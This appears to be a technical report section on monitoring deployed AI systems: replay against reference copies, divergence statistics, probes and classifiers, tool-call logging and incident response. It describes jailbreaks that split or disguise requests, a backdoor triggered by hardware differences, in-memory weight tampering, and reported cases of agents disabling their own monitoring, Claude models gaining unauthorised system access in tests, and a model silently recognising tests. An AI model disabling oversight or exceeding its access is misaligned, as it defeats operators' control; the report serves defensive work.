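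The model gives every candidate token i a score ℓᵢ, and the seed supplies a random number gᵢ for it. The temperature T determines how much the random numbers count. The model chooses the token with the highest total, ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ. If the deployed system wrote token t, the divergence at that position, using the copy's scores, is

δ = maxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T·gₜ)

Suppose the copy's totals are 5.50 for "block", 5.49 for "allow" and 1.50 for "ignore". If the deployed system wrote "block", δ is 0. If it wrote "allow", δ is 0.01, which a rounding error could explain. If it wrote "ignore", δ is 4.00, which a rounding error is very unlikely to explain. The method caps extreme values of δ, averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold. The verifier sets the threshold using runs known to be correct.

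In correct runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on faulty configurations, it distinguished a model with weights compressed to four bits, a common way to save money, from a correct one almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory, to eight bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The evidence builds up slowly because a slightly altered model often still writes the expected token more than 95% of the time.

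These were configuration errors rather than attacks. An intruder who changed the response to one rare input would barely affect an average over thousands of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several detectors in parallel, including some that give more weight to rare, large deviations. For security, the largest δ in each answer is worth monitoring along with the average.

If the system is an agent that uses tools, the recorder also has to save what the tools returned. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) records every input that could vary between runs. Because the replayed model may still act differently, the paper also reports how often it chose the same action. The copy should receive the saved results and have no access to the tools, since an email assistant would otherwise send every message twice.

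### Comparing statistics of behaviour

The statistical approach does not need the same inputs on both sides. The water company could run a week of carefully checked traffic through the copy, then compare those scores with the deployed detector's scores this week. A suitable measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

D = maxₛ |F_live(s) − F_copy(s)|

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. With n independent scores on each side and no real change, D exceeds 1.95 × √(2/n) about once in a thousand comparisons. For 10,000 scores, that is a gap of 2.8 percentage points. Connections from the same machine are not independent, so the company should check this figure against several ordinary weeks.

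Silencing a single alarm changes one score in 10,000, which moves D by at most 0.01 points. The test can therefore detect a broad change in behaviour but not a targeted attack that silences one alarm.

For language models, *API-TAIL* (2026) compares a hosted model with a local copy. It addresses a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The customer sends 200 prompts, and the local copy measures how improbable it finds each response. For a response of L tokens, the score is

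z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the surprisal the copy would expect at that position, and σₜ² is its variance. A response the copy could have written should score near 0. The method first adjusts the temperature so that the scores of the whole batch centre on 0, which absorbs many honest differences in settings. It then counts the responses that still score above 3.

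The alarm threshold comes from simulated audits of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the method finds the count that 95% of audits do not exceed, then uses the largest of these counts as the threshold. On 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. At that maximum rate, a customer who runs one audit a day would get a false alarm about every two weeks.

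When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, an audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitution in one setting, where the substitute was the developer's previous release of the same model. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one chip.

### What each comparison detects

| Event | Replay through the copy | Statistics of behaviour |
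|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the deployed weights | Detects it once a replayed input brings out the change | Detects it if the change affects many answers |
| An update goes wrong on the deployed system only | Detects it | Detects it if the effect is large |
| The inputs drift | Misses it, since both systems receive the new inputs | Often detects it |
| An attacker uses a backdoor present in both | Misses it | Detects it only if the attacker uses it often |
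| An adversarial example or prompt injection succeeds | Misses it, since both systems respond alike | Detects it only if such attacks are common |

Replay is most useful against tampering that happens after the provider made the copy. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes such an attack, demonstrated in the laboratory of Stealthium, which sells a product to detect it. A malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in the chip's memory while the model was running. Checking the hash of the stored file would not reveal this, because the attack changes only the weights in memory. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that attackers can also corrupt a chatbot's answers through the hardware it runs on.

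Replay also catches accidental faults. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It prevented the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so English questions sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters. A copy running the old software would have produced different outputs, but a copy with the same faulty update would have had the same bug. The provider should therefore update the copy only after testing the new version.

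Replay shows whether the system has changed, but not whether its answer is right. The copy inherits any backdoor in the original, so replay depends on the earlier checks of the supply chain. Adversarial examples are a bigger problem for the 2019 argument, in which monitoring was meant to make up for the limits of robustness testing. Spectacles that fool a door camera will also fool its exact copy, so the two outputs will match and the intruder will get in.

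### Whether a threshold of zero can work

The 2019 article acknowledges that a threshold of 0% could make monitoring unworkable, but not for systems that meet its other two requirements, which it says should seldom diverge from the reference copy. This overlooks rounding, a common source of harmless divergence that neither requirement removes.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, the total stays at 1.00 because rounding removes each 0.004. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. One user's answer may therefore depend on how busy the server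 is.

The effect matters when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead and continued from there.

Even very rare differences between the running system and the reference copy can cause many false alarms. If one token in 100,000 differs, the chance that a 1,000-token answer contains at least one difference is 1 − 0.99999^1000, or about 1%. A service that gives 100,000 such answers a day would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day.

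Yuan and colleagues ran one model on a mathematics test with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. With the usual 16-bit numbers, the answers to more than 90% of questions diverged somewhere. Using 32-bit numbers reduced this to 2.2% but doubled the memory and time needed.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on the server. The wording of one model's answers changed on 790 of 1,319 mathematics problems, and another's on 484, but the final numerical answer changed on only 33 and 16. Comparing decisions instead of wording would therefore remove most false alarms, though it would miss tampering that affected only the wording.

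Engineers can also make the output repeatable, but this reduces throughput. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines obtained 1,000 identical runs in 2025 by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size. This cut throughput by about 61.5%, and later work reduced the loss to about 34%. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74% from such methods. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

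The slowdown from making output repeatable has since fallen sharply. Xin and colleagues' system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes. In one test, no token changed in 45,184 comparisons. *Vosti* (2026) goes further, with machine-checked proofs that batching and scheduling cannot change the result.

A zero threshold therefore works for a small, fixed classifier on matching machines and, since 2026, for large language models on servers built for repeatable output. It does not work for a language model on an ordinary server, however carefully the supplier developed the model.

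### Where the copy has to run

The running system and the reference copy can reliably produce the same output only if they use the same model, software, settings and hardware. Karvonen and colleagues found that running one model on two types of NVIDIA chip produced harmless differences large enough to hide a small change in sampling temperature from their usual measure. When the equipment matched, they could detect the change within a few thousand tokens.

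Differences between machines can also conceal an attack. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), researchers at the security company CertiK sent the same greeting to the same model on two machines. The model replied politely on an NVIDIA server chip but made a coding agent open the Calculator program on an Apple computer, even though the weight files had identical hashes. The researchers had trained the model so that a tiny difference in how the machines handle very small numbers determined whether it triggered this action.

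If a provider tested this model only on the NVIDIA chip, the baseline would show harmless behavior even though the system could run commands on customers' computers. The copy used for simulated attacks should therefore run on the same type of chip and the same software as the deployed system. CertiK similarly advises auditing a model where it will run.

But a matching copy would also open the Calculator, so replay would show no divergence. A provider that fears this kind of backdoor could occasionally replay inputs on a different type of machine. It should then compare only actions, such as running a program or sending a file, and ignore differences in wording.

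### Systems that keep learning

A detector that learns from live traffic changes every day, so its outputs will soon differ from those of a reference copy that never receives that traffic, even without an attack. The 2019 article describes AI systems as self-learning but does not explain how to keep the copy synchronized with the running system.

The easiest solution is to let the system learn in stages. The supplier of the water company's detector could retrain it once a month, test the new version, and then replace the deployed model and the reference copy together. Neither would change between releases, so any difference between them would need an explanation. However, the detector would take up to a month to adapt to new equipment on the network.

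If the system has to learn continuously, the copy can receive the same training records in the same order. When training is repeatable, both should end up with the same weights, and a difference would mean something had interfered with training. This comparison does not detect data poisoning, because the poisoned records would change both systems in the same way.

The provider needs a reference copy of the detector that does not learn, and a fixed set of test cases to run on both versions. Suppose an intruder feeds the running detector records that lower its detection rate by half a percentage point a week. Comparing it with the previous week's version, with an alarm threshold of one point, would never raise an alarm, but after ten weeks the detector would be five points worse than the reference copy. Because legitimate learning also changes behaviour, the provider should decide in advance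 which changes are acceptable. For example, it could allow false alarms about new pumps to decrease but not allow the detection rate for staged intrusions to fall.

### Checking a model that someone else runs

A customer who calls a closed model cannot copy its weights, and the model's name does not reliably identify the configuration in use. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied a code that OpenAI returned with each response to identify the configuration behind it. Over two months they sent the same prompt, with the same settings, 11,600 times to each of six model names. The responses under each name contained between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code appeared in more than 18.8% of a name's responses. Four of the six names included a date that was supposed to fix the version. A test result under one name may therefore cover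 many configurations, although the codes do not show whether or how much the behaviour changed.

A third-party host of an open-weight model may not be running the right weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the reference weights. The paper proposes an inexpensive test of a model's identity based on the distribution of its one-token answers. The test works because models are bad at choosing numbers at random, and the numbers they choose too often differ from model to model.

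These tests can fail if the provider is dishonest. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider who recognises the test prompts can tune its system to answer them as expected. The customer should therefore vary the test prompts and mix them with ordinary requests.

The stronger alternatives need the provider's cooperation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points to trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which software and weights it loaded. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this approach sound if the provider sets it up honestly, but expensive at commercial scale.

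A provider could also supply a mathematical proof that it ran the right computation. Karvonen and colleagues called this impractical in 2025, citing a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the steps, and covers models with up to 70 billion weights. Its proofs apply to a standardised version of the model with compressed weights, and do not show that the provider's ordinary service produced the answer.

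### How many alarms are real

Suppose a provider makes a million comparisons a day, 20 of which involve attacks. Suppose also that the comparisons detect 90% of attacks and raise a false alarm on 0.1% of normal answers. They would catch 18 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1.8% of alarms would be real. Checking every alarm at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours a day.

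Normal answers outnumber attacks by 50,000 to one, so the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0018% for half of its alarms to be real.

Automatically running the input through the deployed system again can reduce false alarms. Differences caused by server load often disappear on the second run, while altered weights usually produce the same wrong answer. If this check cleared 95% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, staff would see 68 alarms a day, of which 18 would be real.

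### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. For a threshold τ, the expected daily cost is

cost(τ) = c_F × (N − A) × F(τ) + c_M × A × (1 − D(τ))

N is the number of comparisons and A the number of attacks. F(τ) is the false-alarm rate and D(τ) the share of attacks detected. c_F is the cost of handling a false alarm and c_M the cost of missing an attack.

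The table uses invented but plausible rates for the same million comparisons and 20 attacks. A false alarm costs $10 in staff time, and a missed attack costs $20,000.

| Threshold | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | Daily cost of false alarms | Daily cost of missed attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (any difference) | 99% | 1% | $100,000 | $4,000 | $104,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
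| High | 70% | 0.01% | $1,000 | $120,000 | $121,000 |

The medium threshold is cheapest here. Lowering it to zero would catch 1.8 more attacks a day but cost $90,000 more, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs more than $50,000. Raising it would save $9,000 but miss four more attacks, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs less than $2,250. A water network operator might well put the damage above $50,000, while a shop with a customer-service chatbot might put it below $2,250.

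Staff can measure the false-alarm rate by running a healthy system beside the reference copy for several weeks. To measure the detection rate, they have to tamper with a spare deployment and count how often the comparison reveals the tampering. Attacking only the copy would not measure this rate. Twenty staged attacks are too few, because detecting 18 of them is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%.

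The number of real attacks is usually a guess, so the provider should repeat the calculation with a tenth of that number and with ten times that number. The detection rate must cover only attacks that the comparison can reveal.

### The cost of a second system and the privacy of its inputs

Replaying every request on the reference copy could nearly double the computing bill. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier for a data-centre chip, one extra chip costs about $26,000 a year. Checking a language model's answer costs less than generating it, because a model can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can produce one. The copy also needs staff to maintain it, and it gives intruders a second place to steal the weights. It should have its own accounts and passwords, so that someone who breaks into the deployed system cannot also alter the copy.

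Replaying a random sample of answers takes far less computing power than replaying all of them. Suppose a service gives 100,000 answers a day and tampering affects one in a hundred. A 1% sample would include about ten affected answers a day, which is probably enough to reveal the tampering. But if an attacker needs only one bad answer, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing it. A sensible compromise is to replay every answer that leads to a consequential action, such as opening a door or changing a pump's speed, and to sample the rest.

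Replaying live requests also copies whatever users typed. If a specialist host ran the hospital's model for discharge letters, replay would put patients' details on a second machine, where more people might have access to them. The hospital should remove names before the text reaches either system. Removing them only before the replay would give the copy different text from the running system, so their outputs would diverge.

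If some personal details have to stay, the copy can run inside the same protected environment, compare each answer immediately, and keep only the divergence score. Staff would have to investigate an alarm without the original text, so the host may need to keep flagged cases for a few days under strict access rules. The hospital could also avoid live data by sending letters about invented patients to both systems. This test would reveal a general change in the model, but not tampering that affects only requests unlike the invented letters.

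## Watching live use and responding to alarms

If one input fools both the deployed system and its reference copy, comparing them won't reveal the attack. To notice it, the operator has to examine the deployed system's inputs, the model's internal activity, the outputs, and the actions the system takes with its tools, none of which requires a reference copy.

Most published results come from AI companies that look for customers misusing their chatbots, for example to plan a cyberattack. Some of these customers use jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's safeguards. A hospital or a water company can use the same monitoring techniques, but its attackers have different goals, so it should measure its own error rates. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

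### Inputs

The operator records each input with its time, its source, and the version of the model and settings in use. The source matters because an instruction that is normal from a user is suspicious in a stranger's email.

For a small model, the alarm can be a simple calculation. Suppose connections in the training data for the water company's intrusion detector averaged 400 packets a minute, with a standard deviation of 50. A connection with 700 packets a minute is (700 − 400)/50 = 6 standard deviations above the average, so it would raise an alarm if the threshold were five. This check misses any input whose values all look ordinary, which is what a careful attacker tries to produce.

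For text, a classifier estimates the probability that a message is harmful and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. Attackers can evade the classifier by splitting up a request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a program and asked the model to put them together. Each piece was harmless by itself, so a filter that examined only the input could miss the question.

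### Internal activity

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from harmless and harmful conversations. The simplest kind calculates

s = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b

where xⱼ is the activations at token j, n is the number of tokens, and training sets w and b. A further function converts s into a probability, and the probe raises an alarm if the probability exceeds a threshold. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost.

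Averaging scores over a long input can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose ten consecutive harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 9,990 tokens, all harmless, score −1 each. The average is −0.994, almost the same as for an entirely harmless input. A probe that averages every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result would score this input at 5.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested both designs on requests for help with cyberattacks. Its improved probe also learns which tokens in each run to weight more heavily. The table compares the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that judged the same inputs.

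| Input | Type of error | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long inputs | Missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | Missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
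| Attacks that another model disguised as stories | Missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The improved probe handles long inputs well but misses many of the disguised attacks. Keeping the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a long harmless input has more chances to score high by accident. One related design flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. Using the probe for clear cases and passing uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash worked best. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the measurements are uncertain enough that the ranking could change.

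A probe detects only what resembles its training examples. Nobody can supply examples of a backdoor whose trigger and effect are unknown, and a probe trained to flag requests for cyberattacks is unlikely to detect such a backdoor.

Another approach, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), translates activations into text by training two copies of a language model together. The first copy describes a set of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which pushes the first copy to include useful information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. Training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions,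 so the team checked its findings with other methods.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants such tools because reading a model's answers and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve and can do more of the work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs monitors based on translated activations in production, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Customers of a hosted model cannot install a probe, so they have to ask the supplier what it monitors.

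### Outputs

The operator should save each output with the model version and, for a classifier, its confidence. Some useful alarms are simple rules. For example, a hospital could flag any AI-written discharge letter that mentions a medicine or dose missing from the patient's record. This rule would catch an invented prescription but not a letter that leaves out an allergy.

Detecting forbidden content requires a classifier, which attackers can try to evade by telling the model to disguise its answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which the model replaced the names of sensitive chemicals with "food flavorings". Anthropic therefore switched to a classifier that reads the output together with the input. Disguises also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one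 case and 49% in the other.

The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused an extra 0.38% of conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed. In the 2026 version, a probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial, this version refused 0.05% of real queries, presumably some of them correctly. It needed 3.5% as much extra computing as the older design. If the older design's overhead was close to the published 23.7%, the new system adds less than 1%.

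Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% did not come from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own implementation of the older design, and it refused only 0.073% of real queries.

Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking the 2026 system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably stronger, but luck could explain the difference.

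Anthropic also uses the model to check each conversation for misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each response, and the model then classifies whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so an attack that both missed would not lower them. The method has nevertheless found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

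A false-positive rate of 1% is far too high if each alarm blocks a customer, but workable if the system ranks conversations and staff read only the most urgent. An operator should therefore choose separate thresholds for blocking and for review.

### Actions taken with tools

The software around the model should record every tool call before carrying it out, including the tool, the details of the request and the input that led to it. Alarms can then use exact rules about specific actions. For example, an email assistant might need approval to send any message to an outside address that the user did not type, and a control system could reject any pump speed outside a fixed range. These rules depend on the action itself, so rewording a prompt injection does not avoid triggering them.

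Rules don't catch harm done entirely through permitted steps. An assistant barred from emailing outsiders might still copy a private note into a calendar invitation that an outsider can read. Agents that write and run programs are harder to monitor, because a single call to run a program can lead to thousands of operations. Their operators should also record which files each program opens and which network addresses it contacts.

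An alarm can stop an action automatically or send it to a person for review, as AISI notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in discussing the company's own use of its models, similarly separates monitoring after the event from measures such as blocking classifiers and sandboxes (closed environments for running programs). Later review can reveal a pattern across many small actions, but actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email, need a check beforehand.

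### Keeping the monitor out of the system's reach

An attacker who takes over an AI system gains its permissions. If the system can edit its own monitor or logs, the attacker can turn off the alarm and delete the evidence. The LiteLLM intruder deleted the records of the build jobs. An agent can also disable its monitoring without an attacker's involvement, when the monitoring gets in the way of its task. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

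The monitor should therefore run under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine. The AI system should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them, and a gap in the entries should raise an alarm. Two people should have to approve any change to the monitor's settings. Like the recorder used for replay, the log should be kept outside the system, in the surrounding software and the network.

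A monitor that is a language model needs further protection because the text it reads may contain instructions aimed at it. It should only be able to raise alarms. Self-assessment does not separate the monitor from the model it watches, so the model judging the conversation is the one the attacker has been trying to mislead. Zhang and colleagues sensibly use self-assessment as an additional layer alongside other classifiers.

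### Why recovery is harder than in ordinary software

The steps after an alarm are much the same as for any computer system, but a learned model complicates each one.

| Step | What the organisation does | What makes it harder with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Save the evidence, try to repeat the failure, judge the urgency | The same input may give a different answer, and a restart can erase tampering that exists only in memory |
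| Restrict permissions | Remove tools and outside connections, and stop any retraining | An agent may already have passed code or instructions to other systems |
| Fall back | Switch to fixed rules or a person | Rules may miss what the model was there to find, and staff may be out of practice |
| Restore a known good state | Load an earlier version and its settings | The attack may have begun months before anyone noticed |
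| Trace the cause | Examine logs, data records and changes | Nobody can read the cause from the weights |
| Retrain or replace | Remove the bad data and train again, or change models | No single line contains the fault, and retraining can change other behaviour |
| Retest | Repeat the full test and add the new attack | A backdoor can survive while every test passes |
| Notify | Tell users, suppliers and authorities | It may be unclear which past outputs were wrong |

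Engineers can usually fix a bug in ordinary software by correcting a few lines, but poisoned training records may affect many of a model's weights, and those weights also produce its correct answers. The reliable fix is to remove the records and retrain from a point before the model saw them. This takes hours for a small detector but could cost millions for a large language model, and the operator may have neither the data nor the right to retrain. Further training on clean examples is cheaper, but it only slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied.

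To restore an old version of a model, an organisation needs its weights and the matching settings, system prompt, chat template and software. Vulnerabilities may have been found in that software since it was last used. If the model is hosted, the supplier may have withdrawn the earlier version. If the original pretrained model contained the backdoor, every saved version has it too, and the organisation will have to switch to a different model.

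ETSI acknowledges that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If someone reports that a web page was poisoned, developers can check provenance records to see whether the training data included it. ETSI also recommends logging changes to system prompts, since one edited sentence can alter a model's behaviour as much as an attack can.

An AI incident can have several causes that need different repairs. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured test environment at another firm let the models reach the internet, and that their cyber safeguards were off for the test. Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to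 complete a narrow task. Engineers can correct a network setting quickly, but changing how a model behaves takes more training and testing. The company described its first changes on 31 August, before finishing its analysis, and planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### One alarm, step by step

Suppose the water company stages 200 harmless intrusions a week. Its detector normally misses about ten. The company sets an alarm to go off at 20 or more misses, which chance alone would cause about once in seven years. One week in September, the detector misses 22.

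The engineer on duty saves the logs and a copy of the detector's memory, then stages 400 more intrusions. The detector misses 43, about twice the usual number, so the fall in detection is real. The deployed weights on disk and in memory match the supplier's release, so tampering with the running system is unlikely.

The detector normally has permission to close minor alerts without human approval. The company removes this permission and asks the supplier to pause the monthly retraining, because new data might make things worse. In the meantime, a fixed rule raises an alert whenever a machine outside an approved list sends a command to a pump, and an engineer confirms remote changes by telephone.

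The company and its supplier next check whether the traffic or the model has changed. The supplier has kept each month's version of the model, and the company has kept recordings of its staged intrusions, so they run an old and a new version on old and new recordings.

| Version of the detector | Detected in May's recordings | Detected in September's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| May | 95% | 94% |
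| September | 89% | 89% |

The May version still works on September's recordings, and the September version fails even on old ones, so something went wrong in retraining. If ordinary drift were to blame, for example because new pumps had changed the traffic, the May version would do badly on September's recordings, and the remedy would be to retrain on recent traffic that staff had checked. The versions between May and September detected 93.5%, 92% and 90.5%. Each monthly drop was small enough to look like chance in a test of a few hundred cases.

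The company restores the May version, which is four months old. That version predates the pumps installed in July and raises more false alarms about them, so staff have extra work until a new version is ready.

The September version missed 65 of 600 staged intrusions, about 35 more than usual. Nearly all the extra ones imitated a contractor's remote maintenance session, which is a clue to the cause. According to the provenance records, every version since June was trained on thousands of connections from one contractor's laptop, all labelled harmless. The supplier retrains the September version without those connections, and detection returns to 95%.

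That establishes that the records caused the fall, but not that anyone planted them. A badly configured maintenance tool could have produced similar traffic. Investigators have to examine the laptop to find out, which is ordinary forensic work. Suppose they find malware that gave an outsider control of it.

The company must now assume that the intruder used the blind spot. It runs all the traffic recorded since June through the May version to look for intrusions that the weakened detectors missed. This step is easy to forget, but restoring a model does not undo the decisions it made while it was faulty.

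The supplier then trains a new version from the May one, using later records that staff have checked and excluding any from the laptop. The new version must pass the full robustness test and a fresh set of intrusions disguised as maintenance. It runs beside the May version for several weeks before the company lets it close alerts again.

The company has to start notifying others well before all this is finished. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers water companies, calls for an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, when the company may know only that its detector is performing worse. The company's supplier has to warn its other customers too, since any detector trained on the same records has the same blind spot. ETSI recommends that contracts with users set out how the developer and operator will support them during an incident.

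### Staffing and the privacy of logs

Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five full-time employees, because a year has 8,760 hours and each employee works roughly 1,700 of them. The small hospital has only four IT staff. It could pay an outside service to watch for alarms, but the service would not know whether an odd discharge letter was dangerous. Someone at the hospital with the authority to switch the system off would still have to be reachable at night.

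Some alarms can trigger a response automatically. For example, the letter-writing software could stop producing drafts and give doctors a blank template until the morning. However, an attacker who learns what sets off the alarm can use it to shut the system down repeatedly. Automatic responses are therefore best limited to steps the organisation could tolerate often, which would include switching to a template but probably not stopping the pumps.

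Logs create a conflict between security and privacy. The investigation above needed records going back to May, and a company that deleted everything after 30 days could not have carried it out. But the hospital's logs contain patients' details, and the longer the hospital keeps them, the more people could read or steal them. ETSI's standard requires operators to tell users how they will use and store their data, including whether employees will review it.

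The hospital can reduce the conflict by keeping different parts of the log for different periods. Model versions, alarm scores and tool names reveal little about patients, so the hospital could keep them for a year or more. It could delete the full text after a month unless an alarm has marked the case for investigation. Where the law sets a minimum period, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, the hospital has to keep the logs for at least that long.

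Hashes can preserve some evidence after the text is deleted. If the hospital learns in September that a malicious document was circulating in June, it can hash the document and check whether the system received an exact copy. An ordinary hash does not protect a patient number, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match, so the hospital should include a secret key in the calculation and store the key away from the logs. Investigators still lose some evidence when the text is deleted, because this method cannot find a document that the attacker changed by even one character.

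## Showing that the requirements are met with limited money and staff

An organisation that has secured an AI system well still needs a compliance file to show this to a regulator, an insurer or a customer. The file links each risk to a measure, a test of that measure, the risk that remains, and a named person who accepts that remaining risk. Keeping this file mostly takes staff time, which small firms lack.

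### The compliance file

Here is one possible entry for the water company's intrusion detector. It uses the earlier test in which two of 300 disguised pump commands got past the detector.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An intruder disguises a command that changes a pump's speed |
| Measures | The supplier trains the detector on disguised traffic, and a fixed rule blocks commands from unapproved machines |
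| Test result | Two of 300 attacks succeeded, so the true rate could be as high as 2.1%. The pass mark was 1% |
| Remaining risk | About one undetected command in twenty years |
| Decision | Accept until March, when the supplier delivers a retrained version |
| Owner | The director of operations, by name |
| Reopen if | The model, its permissions or the network changes |

The estimate of remaining risk is based on ten serious attempts a year. At a success rate of 2.1%, 0.21 commands a year would get past the detector. If the fixed rule blocks three-quarters of those, about 0.05 a year would get past both, or about one every twenty years. This holds only if commands that fool the detector are no better than others at getting past the rule, and the entry should state that assumption.

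ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) requires each system to have a named owner with authority to allocate resources and to accept or reduce risks, so an engineer without a budget would not qualify. The specification also calls for "risk traceability", which means linking every measure to the risk it addresses. If someone later proposes switching off the fixed rule to save money, the file shows which risk would return.

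The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four separate responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. The code is for developers of general-purpose AI models, but other organisations can divide responsibilities the same way. A 40-person firm cannot fill four posts, but it can still have someone other than the person who accepts a risk check the evidence.

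A file can also go out of date within days. In the week of the October attack, for example, LiteLLM relaxed its rule for approving releases. If an auditor had copied the rule into a file before the change, the file would then have listed a control that no longer existed. Entries should cite dated evidence from the system itself, such as the current release settings. For the format, Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, points to ETSI's TR 104 119, which covers model cards, fact sheets and other ways of documenting an AI system.

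### Who checks the evidence

ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, refers readers to TS 104 216 for guidance on assessing whether a system conforms to it. In January 2026, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the trade association techUK, described TS 104 216 as still in development. ETSI's *A world first* (May 2026) mentions the implementation guide and mappings to other frameworks, but no assessment method. Without a shared method, two suppliers that both claim conformity may have checked different things. A buyer should ask which method the supplier used and what evidence it has for each "shall" provision.

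Under the AI Act, a system's legal class determines who assesses it. The table follows *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026). A notified body is an outside assessor designated by a national authority.

| System | Who assesses it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Any system below high-risk | Nobody |
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as critical infrastructure and recruitment | The provider |
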